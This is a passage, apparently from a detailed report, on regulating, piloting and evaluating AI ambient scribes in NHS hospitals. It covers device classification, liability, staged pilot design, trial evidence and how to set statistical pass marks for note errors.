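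The MHRA has no blanket classification for scribes, but any scribe that suggests diagnoses or treatments already falls under the medical device rules. The Next Web was therefore only partly right when it reported in August that the MHRA had not classified scribes as medical devices, which left them outside a regime that would test them before use. Device status does not always bring an independent test either. An outside body has to certify products in class IIa and above, which includes scribes that supply decisive information for a diagnosis. The manufacturer of a class I device, the lowest-risk kind, declares for itself that the device complies.

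The duties that apply to medical devices after sale therefore mostly don't apply to an ordinary scribe. According to Bird & Bird's *Ambient Scribing in the NHS*, a device manufacturer's duties include registering the product, monitoring it in use and reporting serious incidents to the MHRA. These duties matter for scribes because hospitals rarely trace an injury back to a transcription error, and a manufacturer with many customers might see a pattern that no single hospital could.

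Few suppliers claimed registration, even when NHS England expected it. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* describes a November 2025 web search that found 118 scribe products, 46 of them clearly available in the UK or the NHS. Only nine claimed class I status, and the researchers could definitely find six of those on the MHRA's register.

NHS England has revised its guidance to match the MHRA's view, but on July 29 it republished a notice that still asked suppliers joining the registry for class I registration. A hospital may also find the older position in a tender document, a policy or a saved copy of the guidance. It should follow the MHRA on device status, though a court could interpret the law differently.

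The Royal College of Physicians objects to the MHRA's position. Its *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* calls scribes "inference machines" because they select what is important enough to include in a summary, which is a fair description of the technology. It also warns that regulators could treat similar products differently because of how their suppliers market them. This is clearly right, since the MHRA's own examples include two scribes with identical functions, only one of which is a device. Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026), however, describes the guidance as a clarification of existing law. If that is correct, the college's objection is largely to how the law defines a device.

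The MHRA expects manufacturers to reduce the risk of invented content through design before relying on warnings. But Bristows points out that the MHRA has no power over software that isn't a medical device, such as an ordinary scribe. For these products, the hospital has to enforce that expectation itself, through DCB0129 and the contract.

### Rules in other countries

The MHRA's guidance does not cover Northern Ireland, where EU device law applies. Bristows reported in July 2026 that the EU had no definitive guidance on scribes, although Norway's regulator had reportedly referred an example to the committee that considers borderline products. A scribe that falls outside the device rules in Liverpool may therefore fall under them in Belfast.

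Yesil (2026), in *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules*, reports that Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, evaluated 12 scribes and found that eight had functions meeting the definition of a medical device. None of the suppliers had registered its software as one, and they relied on standard disclaimers instead. The 12 products may not represent the market, especially if the regulator chose ones it already had doubts about. Still, the result is a good reason to test a product's features before accepting the supplier's description of them.

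US rules differ from Britain's but lead to a similar result. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including software for administrative support and some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration's device rules therefore probably don't cover a scribe that only drafts notes for review, but they may cover one that suggests diagnoses. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance on using AI responsibly, including governance, monitoring and the reporting of safety events.

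### Staged authorisation and the HSSIB investigation

The British rules may change again. The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025, and it published its recommendations a year later. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission wants new AI models to start with the equivalent of a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would use a model under close supervision and tight limits until it was shown to be safe enough for fuller authorisation. HTN, a health technology news site, adds that the early users would be providers that could show they were ready for AI, and that early use would involve extra risk controls and evidence gathering.

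The commission also recommends continuous monitoring of AI devices in real use, a public way to look up their safety records, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. The government has not yet formally responded.

Staged authorisation follows the same reasoning as a local pilot, but the regulator decides when use can expand. It could spare hospitals some duplicated work, since results from the first sites would be available to all of them. But it may do little for ordinary scribes, because the MHRA can authorise only devices. A product that only transcribes and summarises would remain outside the scheme unless the government changed the scope of the law. A hospital would still have to check how well products in the scheme work with its own patients and in its own rooms.

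HSSIB opened an investigation into scribes in hospitals on August 6, 2026. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* explains that adoption is accelerating while the safety implications are not fully understood, and that national work has focused more on efficiency than risk. HSSIB also doubts that the routes for reporting AI incidents are mature enough to reveal emerging dangers. The investigators will look at acute hospital care for adults and ask how scribes have harmed or might harm patients, what the wider risks are, and who people think is accountable for safety, both locally and nationally.

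HSSIB expects to report in summer 2027. Its investigations aim to prevent future harm and don't assign blame or liability, so the report won't settle who pays for an error. A hospital that starts using speech recognition now should keep its test results and incident records in a form it can compare with the findings. Its contract should let it change how it uses the product in response to them.

### How responsibility is divided

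Suppose an epilepsy patient's note says clonazepam 10 mg instead of clobazam 10 mg. The doctor signs it, another clinician prescribes from it, and the patient ends up in intensive care. If this happened in an NHS hospital, the patient would normally claim against the trust that runs it, not the doctor. NHS England warns that the trust may owe the patient a non-delegable duty, which it can't hand over to a supplier. The trust might then try to recover the money from the supplier, but its chances would depend heavily on the contract.

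The doctor could still have to explain the signature to their employer and professional regulator. The supplier might answer that its terms required a clinician to check every note, or that the hospital's own template caused the mistake. NHS England advises hospitals to consider how customising a product, for example by writing templates, affects liability. There is little case law to show how a court would weigh these arguments. The *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes* record that members of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare agreed that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adoption. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, published guidance on indemnity and liability for AI in September 2026.

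In a joint letter to NHS leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA say that users of a scribe remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving anything it produces before care depends on it. This is sensible because the clinician was in the room, knows the patient, and is usually the only person who can notice that the draft lacks something important. Doctors have also long answered for letters that a secretary typed. If nobody in particular is responsible, each person can assume that somebody else has checked.

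But making clinicians responsible improves safety only if they can find the errors, and reviewers often miss them. Doctors also can't see when a supplier has changed its model. According to the BMJ's news report *AI Scribes*, some products discard sound they classify as unimportant before transcribing the recording, and doctors can't see this either. Doctors and patient advocates told the journal that the MHRA's position relies on clinicians to judge products they have no training to assess.

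Under the joint letter, users are responsible for checking every output, but scribes are also meant to free up clinicians' time for additional appointments. If a hospital fills all the time saved with extra patients, clinicians will have less time for the review that its safety case depends on. That hospital should share responsibility for errors that clinicians miss because they are rushed.

The Royal College of Physicians argues that leaving scribes outside the device rules shifts responsibility onto clinicians and trusts. This is partly right, because the supplier then has fewer duties to a regulator. But device registration would not by itself make the supplier pay, and the clinician would still have to sign the note.

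It makes more sense to divide responsibility by who could have prevented the error. The supplier controls the recogniser, language model and updates, so it should answer for a drug name that its product repeatedly gets wrong or a change it didn't announce. The hospital chooses the product, microphones and templates, and decides how much time staff have for review. The clinician should answer for signing a note unread or missing an error that a careful colleague would have caught under the same conditions.

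A court may not divide responsibility this way, so the hospital should write as much of the division as possible into the contract. The joint letter advises boards to secure the right to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes in what the product does, including when the supplier updates its AI model. The contract should also specify who pays if the supplier breaks these terms.

None of this helps if nobody can establish where the error came from. A patient in England usually has three years from learning of an injury and its likely cause to bring a claim, but the supplier may have deleted the audio within weeks of the recording. Keeping every recording for years would create a large store of private conversations. A reasonable compromise is to keep the draft note, the signed note and a record of the software version for the whole claim period, and to preserve the audio and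 transcript as soon as anyone reports a possible error. The hospital could then show whether a wrong drug name was already in the draft, although without the audio it may never know what the doctor said.

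## Running a pilot in stages

A pilot is safest if it first tests the system where errors can't reach patients, and only then allows the system's text into the record. The pilot can have four stages. After each one, the hospital compares the results with pass marks it set in advance, then continues, repeats the stage or stops.

| Stage | Question it answers | Who bears the risk | What the hospital records | What ends it |
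|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Does the product make dangerous errors on speech like ours? | Nobody receiving care, though real recordings carry a privacy risk | The transcript, the draft note and every error | Reviewers have graded the whole test set |
| Silent running | How do drafts from our real clinics compare with the notes we write now? | Patients, but only through loss of privacy | The audio, the draft and the clinician's own signed note | Auditors have checked the planned number of consultations |
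| Supervised use | How many errors remain after our clinicians review the drafts? | Patients of a small group of clinicians | The audio, the draft, the signed note and the time spent on review | Auditors have checked the planned number, or a stop rule applies |
| Stepwise extension | Do the results hold in other departments? | Patients of each new department | The same items, for a smaller sample | Each department passes or stops |

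### Replay

In the replay stage, the hospital runs its test recordings through each product and grades the drafts. Staff should play the recordings aloud in a clinic room, because feeding the audio files straight into the software would not test the microphone.

McLeod Health, a group of seven hospitals in the Carolinas, used live simulations instead, which Frost, Collier and colleagues describe in *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI*. Three physicians held 15 scripted consultations with staff who played the patients. The consultations included difficult accents, interruptions and relatives who contradicted the patient. Three of the four suppliers recorded in the room and handed over their notes immediately, with no chance to edit them. This was stricter than Ontario's test. A panel of 25 people then ranked the notes without knowing which supplier had produced them.

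A ranking can mislead because even the best product may be unsafe. McLeod also didn't buy the product whose notes ranked highest. That product scored 57 points to the runner-up's 44, but physicians and technical reviewers preferred the runner-up for its broader functions, such as help with billing codes. The choice may have been sensible, but McLeod's leaders then cancelled a planned side-by-side trial of the two products, so they never found out whether they had given up any accuracy.

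### Silent running

During silent running, the scribe records real consultations, but its drafts go to a separate store that clinicians, coders and letter-writing software can't access. The clinician writes and signs the note as usual. Auditors then compare the draft and the signed note with the recording. Because both describe the same consultation, differences between patients can't explain any difference in their error rates.

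Auditors will sometimes find a dangerous error in the clinician's own note, such as the wrong dose of clobazam. The hospital needs a rule for this before the pilot starts. The simplest rule is that the auditor tells the clinician the same day and still counts the error in the results.

Silent running can make a scribe look worse than it would be in use. Clinicians in the Midlands study learned to say their reasoning aloud so that the scribe would capture it, but a clinician who is writing the note anyway has no reason to do this, so the drafts will probably omit more. Silent running also compares an unreviewed draft with a finished note.

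In a silent pilot, the scribe drafts notes but clinicians still write their own. This can make the scribe look safer than it is, because it doesn't test whether clinicians catch errors in the drafts or whether notes reach the right patient's record. A hospital could ask some clinicians to correct the drafts in a test system at the end of the day, but they would probably catch more errors than in ordinary use because they would already have written their own notes on the same patients.

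### Supervised use

A small group of clinicians now uses the scribe for real notes, which they review and sign. Auditors from outside the group compare a random sample of drafts and signed notes with the recordings. The clinicians shouldn't know in advance which notes the auditors will choose.

Suppose the auditors check 300 notes and find that 30 of the drafts contained one clinically significant error each. The clinicians corrected 21 of these errors and missed nine, so the catch rate is 70% and the residual error rate is 3%. If the hospital had relied on the clinicians' own reports, it would have counted at most the 21 errors they noticed. It would have estimated a draft error rate of at most 7% instead of 10%, and a residual error rate of zero.

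Auditors should check notes within a day or two, so that clinicians can correct the record before anyone acts on it. Auditors should also log errors that clinicians introduced while editing.

A pilot with a small group can reveal faults in the hospital's own set-up as well as in the product. At the University of Wisconsin, a change to the note template cut the accuracy of diagnosis codes from 79% to 35%, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025). The team found the problem before its main trial of the scribe began, and accuracy recovered after the team redesigned the template and trained users. A test of the scribe's drafts alone could have missed the problem.

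The main danger in this stage is that clinicians review notes more carefully than they will later, because the tool is new and they know about the audit. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026) that after 49 perfect notes he would not be fully attentive to the fiftieth. UCSF has no technical way to ensure that physicians read notes before signing them. A hospital should compare the catch rate in the first and last weeks of supervised use. If the rate is falling, the average for the whole period overstates how many errors clinicians will catch later.

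### Stepwise extension

Each new department has its own drug names, rooms and types of patient, so it needs its own replay recordings and a short audit. The hospital should report results for each department separately. Suppose auditors find errors in 2% of 900 signed notes from outpatient clinics and 8% of 100 from a stroke unit. The combined rate is 2.6%, which hides the problem in the stroke unit.

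A pilot can still expand quickly. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, began its pilot with 18 physicians in July 2023. Less than two years later, over 3,000 physicians could use the scribe, according to Medical Economics.

Vanderbilt University's health system opened an ambient scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on one day in January 2025, rather than in stages. Wright, Nall and colleagues (2026), in *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*, report that 1,223 clinicians had used it by the end of March and that demand for technical support stayed manageable. Only 22% of those surveyed replied, and 91% of these 209 respondents said they would be disappointed to lose it. The study is good evidence that a simultaneous launch is practical, but it doesn't show that the notes were safe, because it measured use, support and satisfaction.

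Closely monitoring the extension of a pilot doesn't help much if the hospital tracks the wrong measures. Clinical Excellence Queensland's *AI Scribe* describes a health service that tracked adoption, time savings and effects on workflow during its rollout. All three could show good results even if clinicians were signing notes with wrong doses.

### Choosing clinicians, clinics and uses

Volunteers are easier to recruit, but a hospital learns more from a random or whole-clinic group. McLeod, for example, limited its 90-day pilot to physicians in the top 30% for documentation efficiency. The pilot enrolled 49 clinicians, but the analysis covered only the 23 who met its conditions, which included using the scribe in more than 20% of their consultations. A clinician who stopped using the scribe after finding a dangerous error in the first week would not have been in the results. McLeod also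 weighed costs against benefits without setting fixed benchmarks for success, and it began the system-wide rollout in January 2025, just after the pilot.

A Swedish evaluation has a similar weakness. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, 2026) covers notes by 1,295 clinicians at the health care company Capio, but its survey results come from 177 who had used the scribe for at least three months and created more than 100 notes with it.

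Clinicians can also choose to use the scribe in their easiest consultations. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a US emergency department where clinicians used a scribe for 976 of 8,740 eligible visits. One-tenth of the users accounted for 70.5% of the visits with a scribe, and use was concentrated in less urgent visits without an interpreter. A pilot should therefore list every eligible consultation and, where the clinician didn't use the scribe, the reason.

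The first department should be one where a missed error is likely to be caught before it causes harm, such as a clinic with many planned follow-up visits. This lowers the risk but gives little evidence of how the system performs in harder settings. An NHS-sponsored evaluation in London instead covered nine sites, including hospitals, GP practices, mental health services and ambulance teams, according to EMJ's *AI-Scribe Shows Major NHS Benefits*. A broad trial can show where a scribe is useful, but unless it is very large, each setting contributes too few notes to show a safety problem there. A single hospital will usually learn more by starting in one department and adding a deliberately difficult one early in the extension.

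Some uses, most clearly spoken drug orders, are too dangerous for a first pilot. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians found drafts with a wrong dose in the plan and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not what the doctor had proposed. If software turned text like this into an order, a pharmacy could dispense the drug before anyone compared the order with the conversation. Clinicians should enter prescriptions in the prescribing system themselves, and the note can copy the drug and dose from there. Resuscitation and chemotherapy planning are also poor places to start, because resuscitation leaves little time to correct a mistake and mistakes in chemotherapy can have severe consequences.

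Excluding drug orders from the pilot doesn't remove dose errors, because another clinician can still prescribe from a wrong dose in a letter. The pilot's results also don't apply to anything the hospital excluded, so it would need to test speech recognition for orders separately if it later wanted to use it for them.

### Recordings, consent and a comparison group

Auditors need audio to check transcripts against, but some products don't keep it. Capio's scribe, for example, processes speech as it arrives and stores no recording, which protects patients' privacy. A reasonable compromise is to keep audio only for consultations in the audit sample and delete it after about a month, unless someone reports a possible error. If the product can't save audio, the hospital can use a separate recorder, which also captures words that the scribe's microphone missed.

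Clinicians should ask patients separately whether the scribe may listen and whether the hospital may keep the recording for a safety check, because some people will accept a scribe but not a stored recording. Capio tells patients that they can decline without any effect on their care, and a pilot should do the same.

Refusal rates vary widely. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that 22 patients declined in the University of Wisconsin's trial, less than 0.1% of those asked. Medical Economics reports that just under 10% declined in a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The way clinicians asked may explain some of the difference. A hospital should count refusals to each question separately, because if many patients refuse the audit recording, the audited notes may not represent the rest.

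A pilot also needs a comparison group, because clinicians' notes can change for reasons unrelated to the scribe. In the UCLA trial, physicians who used a scribe called Nabla cut their average time per note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a drop of 15%. But *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), the published trial, reports a 9.5% reduction relative to physicians without a scribe. The two percentages may come from slightly different calculations, but the physicians without a scribe seem to have become faster too. Without a comparison group, the hospital would have credited Nabla with the whole 15%. Error rates can also shift when new junior doctors arrive or the hospital changes a template.

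Starting clinicians in randomly assigned waves is often the most practical design. In the Wisconsin trial, 66 clinicians started in three groups at different times, so those still waiting served as the comparison group and everyone eventually got the scribe. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* explains that starting everyone at once would have been impractical.

Another option is to compare each clinician's sessions with and without the scribe, as *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026) did in Singapore. This prevents differences between clinicians from distorting the result. However, clinicians used to speaking their findings aloud for the scribe may keep doing so in sessions without it.

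### A pilot in which physicians graded their own notes

The UC Davis pilot is one of the few that counted errors in notes from real consultations. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. They assessed 356 of their own drafts, usually on the day of the visit, using a form that took a median of 38 seconds to complete.

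| Finding | Notes | Share of the 356 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 | 18.0% |
| Invented content | 41 | 11.5% |
| Accidental inclusion, such as a remark attributed to the wrong person | 33 | 9.3% |
| Bias | 4 | 1.1% |
| Any error with a severity of 4 or 5 out of 5 | 19 | 5.3% |

The most severe errors included omitting a CT scan that the doctor had discussed and falsely stating that the patient should continue the current dose of metformin. If the assessed notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. How many of those errors reached the record is unknown, because the physicians graded drafts and nobody audited the signed notes.

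The physicians could also report only what they noticed. In the experiment by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians found about half of the omissions even though they were looking for them. If the Davis physicians did equally well and each affected note had one omission, the true share of notes with an omission would be about 36%, rather than the reported 18%. But the form asked whether the draft left out anything the physician would have included, so some of the reported omissions may have reflected preference.

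The mix of physicians and the number of notes they assessed may also have affected the results. Each physician was asked to assess 20 notes, but most assessed fewer. Of the 31 physicians, 23 worked in family or internal medicine and only two in paediatrics.

The supplier provided data on how much the physicians had edited 960 of the notes. They changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes unedited. These figures are a poor substitute for an error count. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34% of the words, more than any other specialty with data, yet they rated no error in the 26 notes they assessed as posing any risk. They may have preferred a different style.

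Sanmark's evaluation shows another problem with editing data. It analysed 236,153 notes and excluded another 138,196 that had no recorded editing time, more than a third of the combined total. Clinicians may have discarded those notes, edited them later in the record system or used them as the scribe wrote them. The last group matters most for safety, so a pilot should record which drafts enter the record unchanged.

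The Davis form is still worth using because it costs little. A hospital could ask every clinician to fill it in and have auditors check some of the same notes against recordings. Comparing the two would show what share of errors clinicians report, which would make the form's figures easier to interpret after the audit ends.

### What the randomised trials measured

Randomised trials are the best evidence on whether scribes save time, but the two that NEJM AI published in 2025 provide much less information about safety.

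The UCLA trial randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or no scribe for two months. Nabla users spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX users spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the saving in those visits may have been larger.

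The trial reported one mild adverse event. Physicians used a scribe in about 15,000 visits, so this is some evidence against frequent, obvious injuries. But an adverse event gets into the results only if someone connects it to the note. A two-month trial would also miss most of the harm from a lost follow-up plan, which may take a year to appear.

The trial relied on surveys to measure accuracy. Physicians reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", averaging 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. "Occasionally" could mean one note in ten to one physician and one in 200 to another, and the scores don't include errors that physicians missed.

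In the 24-week Wisconsin trial, clinicians with an AI scribe called Abridge spent about 22 minutes less per day on documentation, according to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. They also reported less exhaustion. When Afshar and Baumann excluded the most extreme readings, clinicians still spent about 20 minutes less per day on notes, but the reduction in work outside normal hours was no longer statistically significant.

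The Wisconsin team also scored the quality of 7,966 notes. Accuracy averaged 4.44 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.93. Some notes must have scored below 4, because the standard deviation could not have been above 0.5 if every score were between 4 and 5. The average doesn't show whether those notes had a wrong dose or a harmless slip. The trial also provides little evidence about consultations with an interpreter, because 98% of the patients preferred to speak English.

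Suppliers can change a scribe in the middle of a trial. Afshar and Baumann had no notice of sudden updates, and they warn that a scribe is not guaranteed to work the same way in week 15 as in week 2. Consultant360 reports no drift in the software's performance during the trial. But the trial's drift checks tracked only time spent on notes, work outside normal hours and how often clinicians used the scribe. An update that made the scribe confuse more drug names might not have affected any of these measures.

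### Before-and-after studies and time savings

*Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (September 2026) studied hospital staff in several professions at several sites before and after they started using a scribe. It measured documentation time, note quality, and clinicians' and patients' experience, and found that the scribe reduced the burden of documentation. Its setting is closer to a hospital rollout than that of most trials, which took place in outpatient clinics. But a before-and-after study can't separate the scribe's effect from anything else that changed between the two periods. A higher quality score also doesn't rule out more dangerous errors. In the Gold Coast trial, the scribe's notes scored higher overall but lower for accuracy.

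*Ambient scribe in general practice* used outside observers to time consultations before and after GPs got a scribe, and found that documentation took 42.7 seconds less per consultation. The notes became longer and recorded more examination findings and plans, but fewer symptoms. The scribe may have omitted symptoms that mattered, or GPs may previously have recorded some that didn't. Comparing the notes with recordings could distinguish between these explanations, which counting entries can't do.

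Studies that express the saving as a percentage report very different results.

| Study | Comparison | Reduction in documentation time |
|---|---|---|
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, DAX | Physicians randomly assigned to no scribe | 1.7%, possibly due to chance |
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Nabla | Physicians randomly assigned to no scribe | 9.5% |
| Tan and Heng | The same nine clinicians' sessions without a scribe, timed by observers | 15.0% |
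| Frost and colleagues | 23 selected clinicians' own earlier figures | 28.3% |
| Sanmark | 177 established users' estimates of their time with and without a scribe | 29% |

In this small set, studies with weaker comparisons reported larger savings. Differences between products and clinics may explain part of the pattern, but selecting committed users and relying on memory probably both inflate the results. A hospital should base its budget on the figures from the randomised trials. *Beyond Time Saved*, a review of 23 studies, supports a real but variable reduction in workload and rates the studies' quality as generally low.

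Time savings alone can lead to a rollout. Metro South Health in Queensland extended a scribe across its services after a trial in which 92% of clinicians reported spending less time on administration. Only 56% said the scribe was equal or better at documentation, and the published outcomes include no error rate. ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) reports that the study of time savings at five US academic health centres didn't assess note quality or clinical outcomes either.

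Some trials aim to measure safety. The Premier of South Australia (2025) announced one at a women's and children's health service that would test the safety, quality and fairness of a commercial AI scribe's drafts.

### A pilot plan for a 40-clinician department

This plan is for an invented neurology outpatient department in England. The audit numbers only illustrate the workload, and a hospital using the plan should replace them with sample sizes based on its own pass marks. The stages that involve patients take 16 weeks, within NHS England's four-month limit.

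| Time | Who takes part | What happens | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before week 1 | Staff and actors | Staff replay the test set in a clinic room. It includes similar drug names, dose changes, seizure dates and driving advice. | Reject any product that fails |
| Weeks 1–3 | All 40 clinicians | Silent running. Auditors check three consultations per clinician (120). | Continue, wait for a fix or stop |
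| Weeks 4–11 | 12 clinicians drawn at random, and 12 others as a comparison group | Supervised use. Each week, auditors check three notes per scribe user (288 in total) and one per comparison clinician (96 in total). | Stop early if a stop rule applies |
| Week 12 | The department's lead, the clinical safety officer, the auditors and a patient representative | They review the results, with separate figures for telephone visits and visits where a drug changed. | Extend, repeat or stop |
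| Weeks 13–16 | 14 more clinicians, drawn at random | Auditors check one note per new user each week (56). | Approve or refuse full use |
| After approval | The last 14 clinicians | They start with the same weekly audit for their first month. | Continue or suspend |

The department also agrees on some rules before it starts:

- Nobody uses the scribe for drug orders or urgent admissions. Clinicians enter every prescription in the prescribing system.
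- Visits with an interpreter take part in silent running, but the scribe writes no real notes for them until their own results pass.
- Clinicians ask separately about the scribe and the audit recording, and log every refusal. They also log each eligible visit in which they didn't use the scribe.
- The hospital deletes audit recordings after 30 days unless someone reports a possible error.
- The auditors are neurology clinicians from outside the department. A computer chooses the notes they check.
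- An auditor who finds a clinically significant error in a signed note tells the clinician the same day. The clinician corrects the record and contacts the patient if necessary.
- If the supplier updates the product, staff replay the test set before anyone uses the new version, and the hospital reports results for the two versions separately.
- The clinical safety officer can suspend the scribe at any time without asking for permission.

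The first 11 weeks require 504 audits. If each takes 45 minutes, including listening to the recording, the total is 378 hours, or about 34 hours a week, which is close to a full-time post even without a second reviewer. A department that can't provide this much time should start with fewer clinicians and roll out the scribe more slowly, rather than let users audit their own notes.

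## Setting pass marks and sample sizes

To test whether a system is "safe enough", a hospital has to write down what counts as an error, how many notes with errors it will accept and how many notes it will check. If the aim is vague, such as "high accuracy", people who have spent months preparing a rollout can accept almost any result. The hospital should therefore set the numbers and the reviewers' instructions before supervised use begins. Fox and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions alone can change the error count several-fold.

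### Published limits

No regulator appears to have published a maximum error rate for speech recognition in medical records. The MHRA's guidance covers which scribes are medical devices, but not the safe use of other scribes. NHS England tells hospitals to define their own accuracy metrics but does not suggest a figure.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which wrote voluntary guidance with the Joint Commission, released a set of tests for ambient scribes in July 2026. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* acknowledges that nobody has validated a universal limit for clinically significant errors. CHAI tells each hospital to set its own maximum in advance and to aim for zero known errors at sign-off. That aim is sensible, but it doesn't limit undetected errors. CHAI also wants drafts to average well under 3.0 potentially harmful errors each, the average in Anderson's test of five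 scribes. A product that made one such error in every draft would meet that standard.

The nearest thing to a numerical pass mark comes from the Association for Healthcare Documentation Integrity (AHDI), a professional body for transcriptionists and scribes. Its *Healthcare Documentation Quality Assessment and Management Best Practices* (2025) recommends a minimum score of 98 out of 100 for documents that human specialists or scribes produce. In one of its two scoring methods, a document loses 3 points for each critical error, such as a wrong drug, dose or side, so one such error is enough to fail it.

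But AHDI also recommends averaging the scores of several documents. Two documents with one critical error each and one perfect document average 98, so a batch could pass with critical errors in two-thirds of its documents. The other method divides the points lost by the number of lines, so a document of 150 lines can contain a critical error and still score 98. AHDI acknowledges that this method has a weakness with long documents.

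AHDI's mark of 98 is not a limit for AI systems, and it doesn't cover notes that clinicians write themselves, since AHDI moved those to a separate resource in 2025. A hospital can use AHDI's list of critical errors, but it should count the notes that contain these errors instead of averaging scores.

### Absolute, relative and severity limits

An absolute limit is a fixed maximum, such as clinically significant errors in 3% of signed notes. It is easy to understand and doesn't depend on the quality of the hospital's current notes. However, it can block an improvement. If 5% of clinicians' own notes have such an error and the scribe would cut that to 4%, the scribe would still fail a 3% limit.

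A relative limit compares the scribe with current practice. In a non-inferiority test, the hospital first chooses a margin, the largest increase in errors it would tolerate. The scribe passes only if the upper bound on the increase is below that margin:

Upper bound = (p₁ − p₂) + 1.645 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of notes affected with and without the scribe, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of notes checked. Using 1.645 gives 95% confidence that the true increase is no larger than the bound.

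Suppose auditors check 300 notes in each group and find 15 affected notes in each. The observed difference is zero, but with so few notes the upper bound on the difference is 2.9 percentage points, so the scribe fails a 2-point margin. If the true rate were 5% in both groups, the hospital would need about 1,470 notes per group for an 80% chance of passing.

Requiring only "no statistically significant difference" is a much weaker test. If auditors found 24 affected notes with the scribe and 15 without, that would be 60% more with the scribe, but the difference would not be significant at the usual 5% level. Checking fewer notes would make this test even easier to pass.

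A scribe can meet a relative limit and still be poor if the notes it is compared with are poor. In one study, for example, surgical interns left out more than a quarter of the important points. If each new version is allowed to be 2 points worse than the last, errors can rise by 6 points over three updates, so the hospital should keep comparing new versions with the original baseline. A margin above zero, which allows more errors than the baseline, is justified only if the scribe offers a benefit such as time saved for patients.

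Both kinds of limit can hide a change in severity. If a scribe removed 30 vague follow-up instructions but added two tenfold overdoses, the total would improve. A combined score can also hide severity, as *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the report of the UC Davis pilot, shows. Each note can score up to 4 points, and a note whose only fault is one error of the highest severity still gets 3. The median score was 4, although 19 of the 356 drafts had an error in the top two grades of severity.

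The hospital should therefore set a separate limit for grave errors, meaning those that could kill or permanently injure a patient. Listing these errors is better than leaving the grade to each auditor. In the Davis pilot, a false statement that a patient was on methadone got a severity grade of 3, while a false statement that a patient had diabetes got a 4. Other physicians might have reversed those grades. The list could include a wrong high-risk drug, a tenfold dose error, a missing drug allergy and the wrong side in a surgical referral.

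A scribe should have to meet every limit separately, so that good results elsewhere can't make up for inaccurate notes, as they could in Ontario's points system.

### What a clean sample can prove

Grave errors are rare, so a pilot may find none. The usual formula then gives a margin of error of zero, which wrongly implies that the scribe never makes grave errors. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns that the common approximations can't handle this case.

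The rule of three can. If a share p of all notes has a grave error, the chance that n randomly chosen notes are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. At any higher error rate, a sample of this size would contain no errors less than 5% of the time. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors and sees no cardiac arrests. The true risk could still be as high as 3%.

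If all 356 drafts in the Davis pilot had been free of grave errors, the upper bound on the rate of affected notes would have been 3/356, or 0.84%. At that rate, about 64 of the pilot's 7,545 notes would contain grave errors. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a hospital needs to check about 3,000 notes and find no grave errors.

The 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 if auditors find one affected note and to 6.3 if they find two. A hospital that finds one grave error would therefore need about 4,700 notes instead of 3,000 to show the same rate.

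Requiring 3,000 notes without a grave error will also reject many good products. A scribe with a true grave error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, would have a 78% chance of making at least one such error in 3,000 notes. The hospital can reduce the risk of rejecting a good product by checking more notes and allowing a few errors, but this adds to the cost. For grave errors, rejecting a good product is usually less serious than accepting a bad one.

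### Correcting for notes by the same clinician

The rule of three assumes that notes are independent, but notes by one clinician tend to be alike because the accent, room, patients and review habits are the same. In the Davis pilot, the average share of words a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. If a few clinicians hardly review their drafts, most of the missed errors may be in their notes.

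Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

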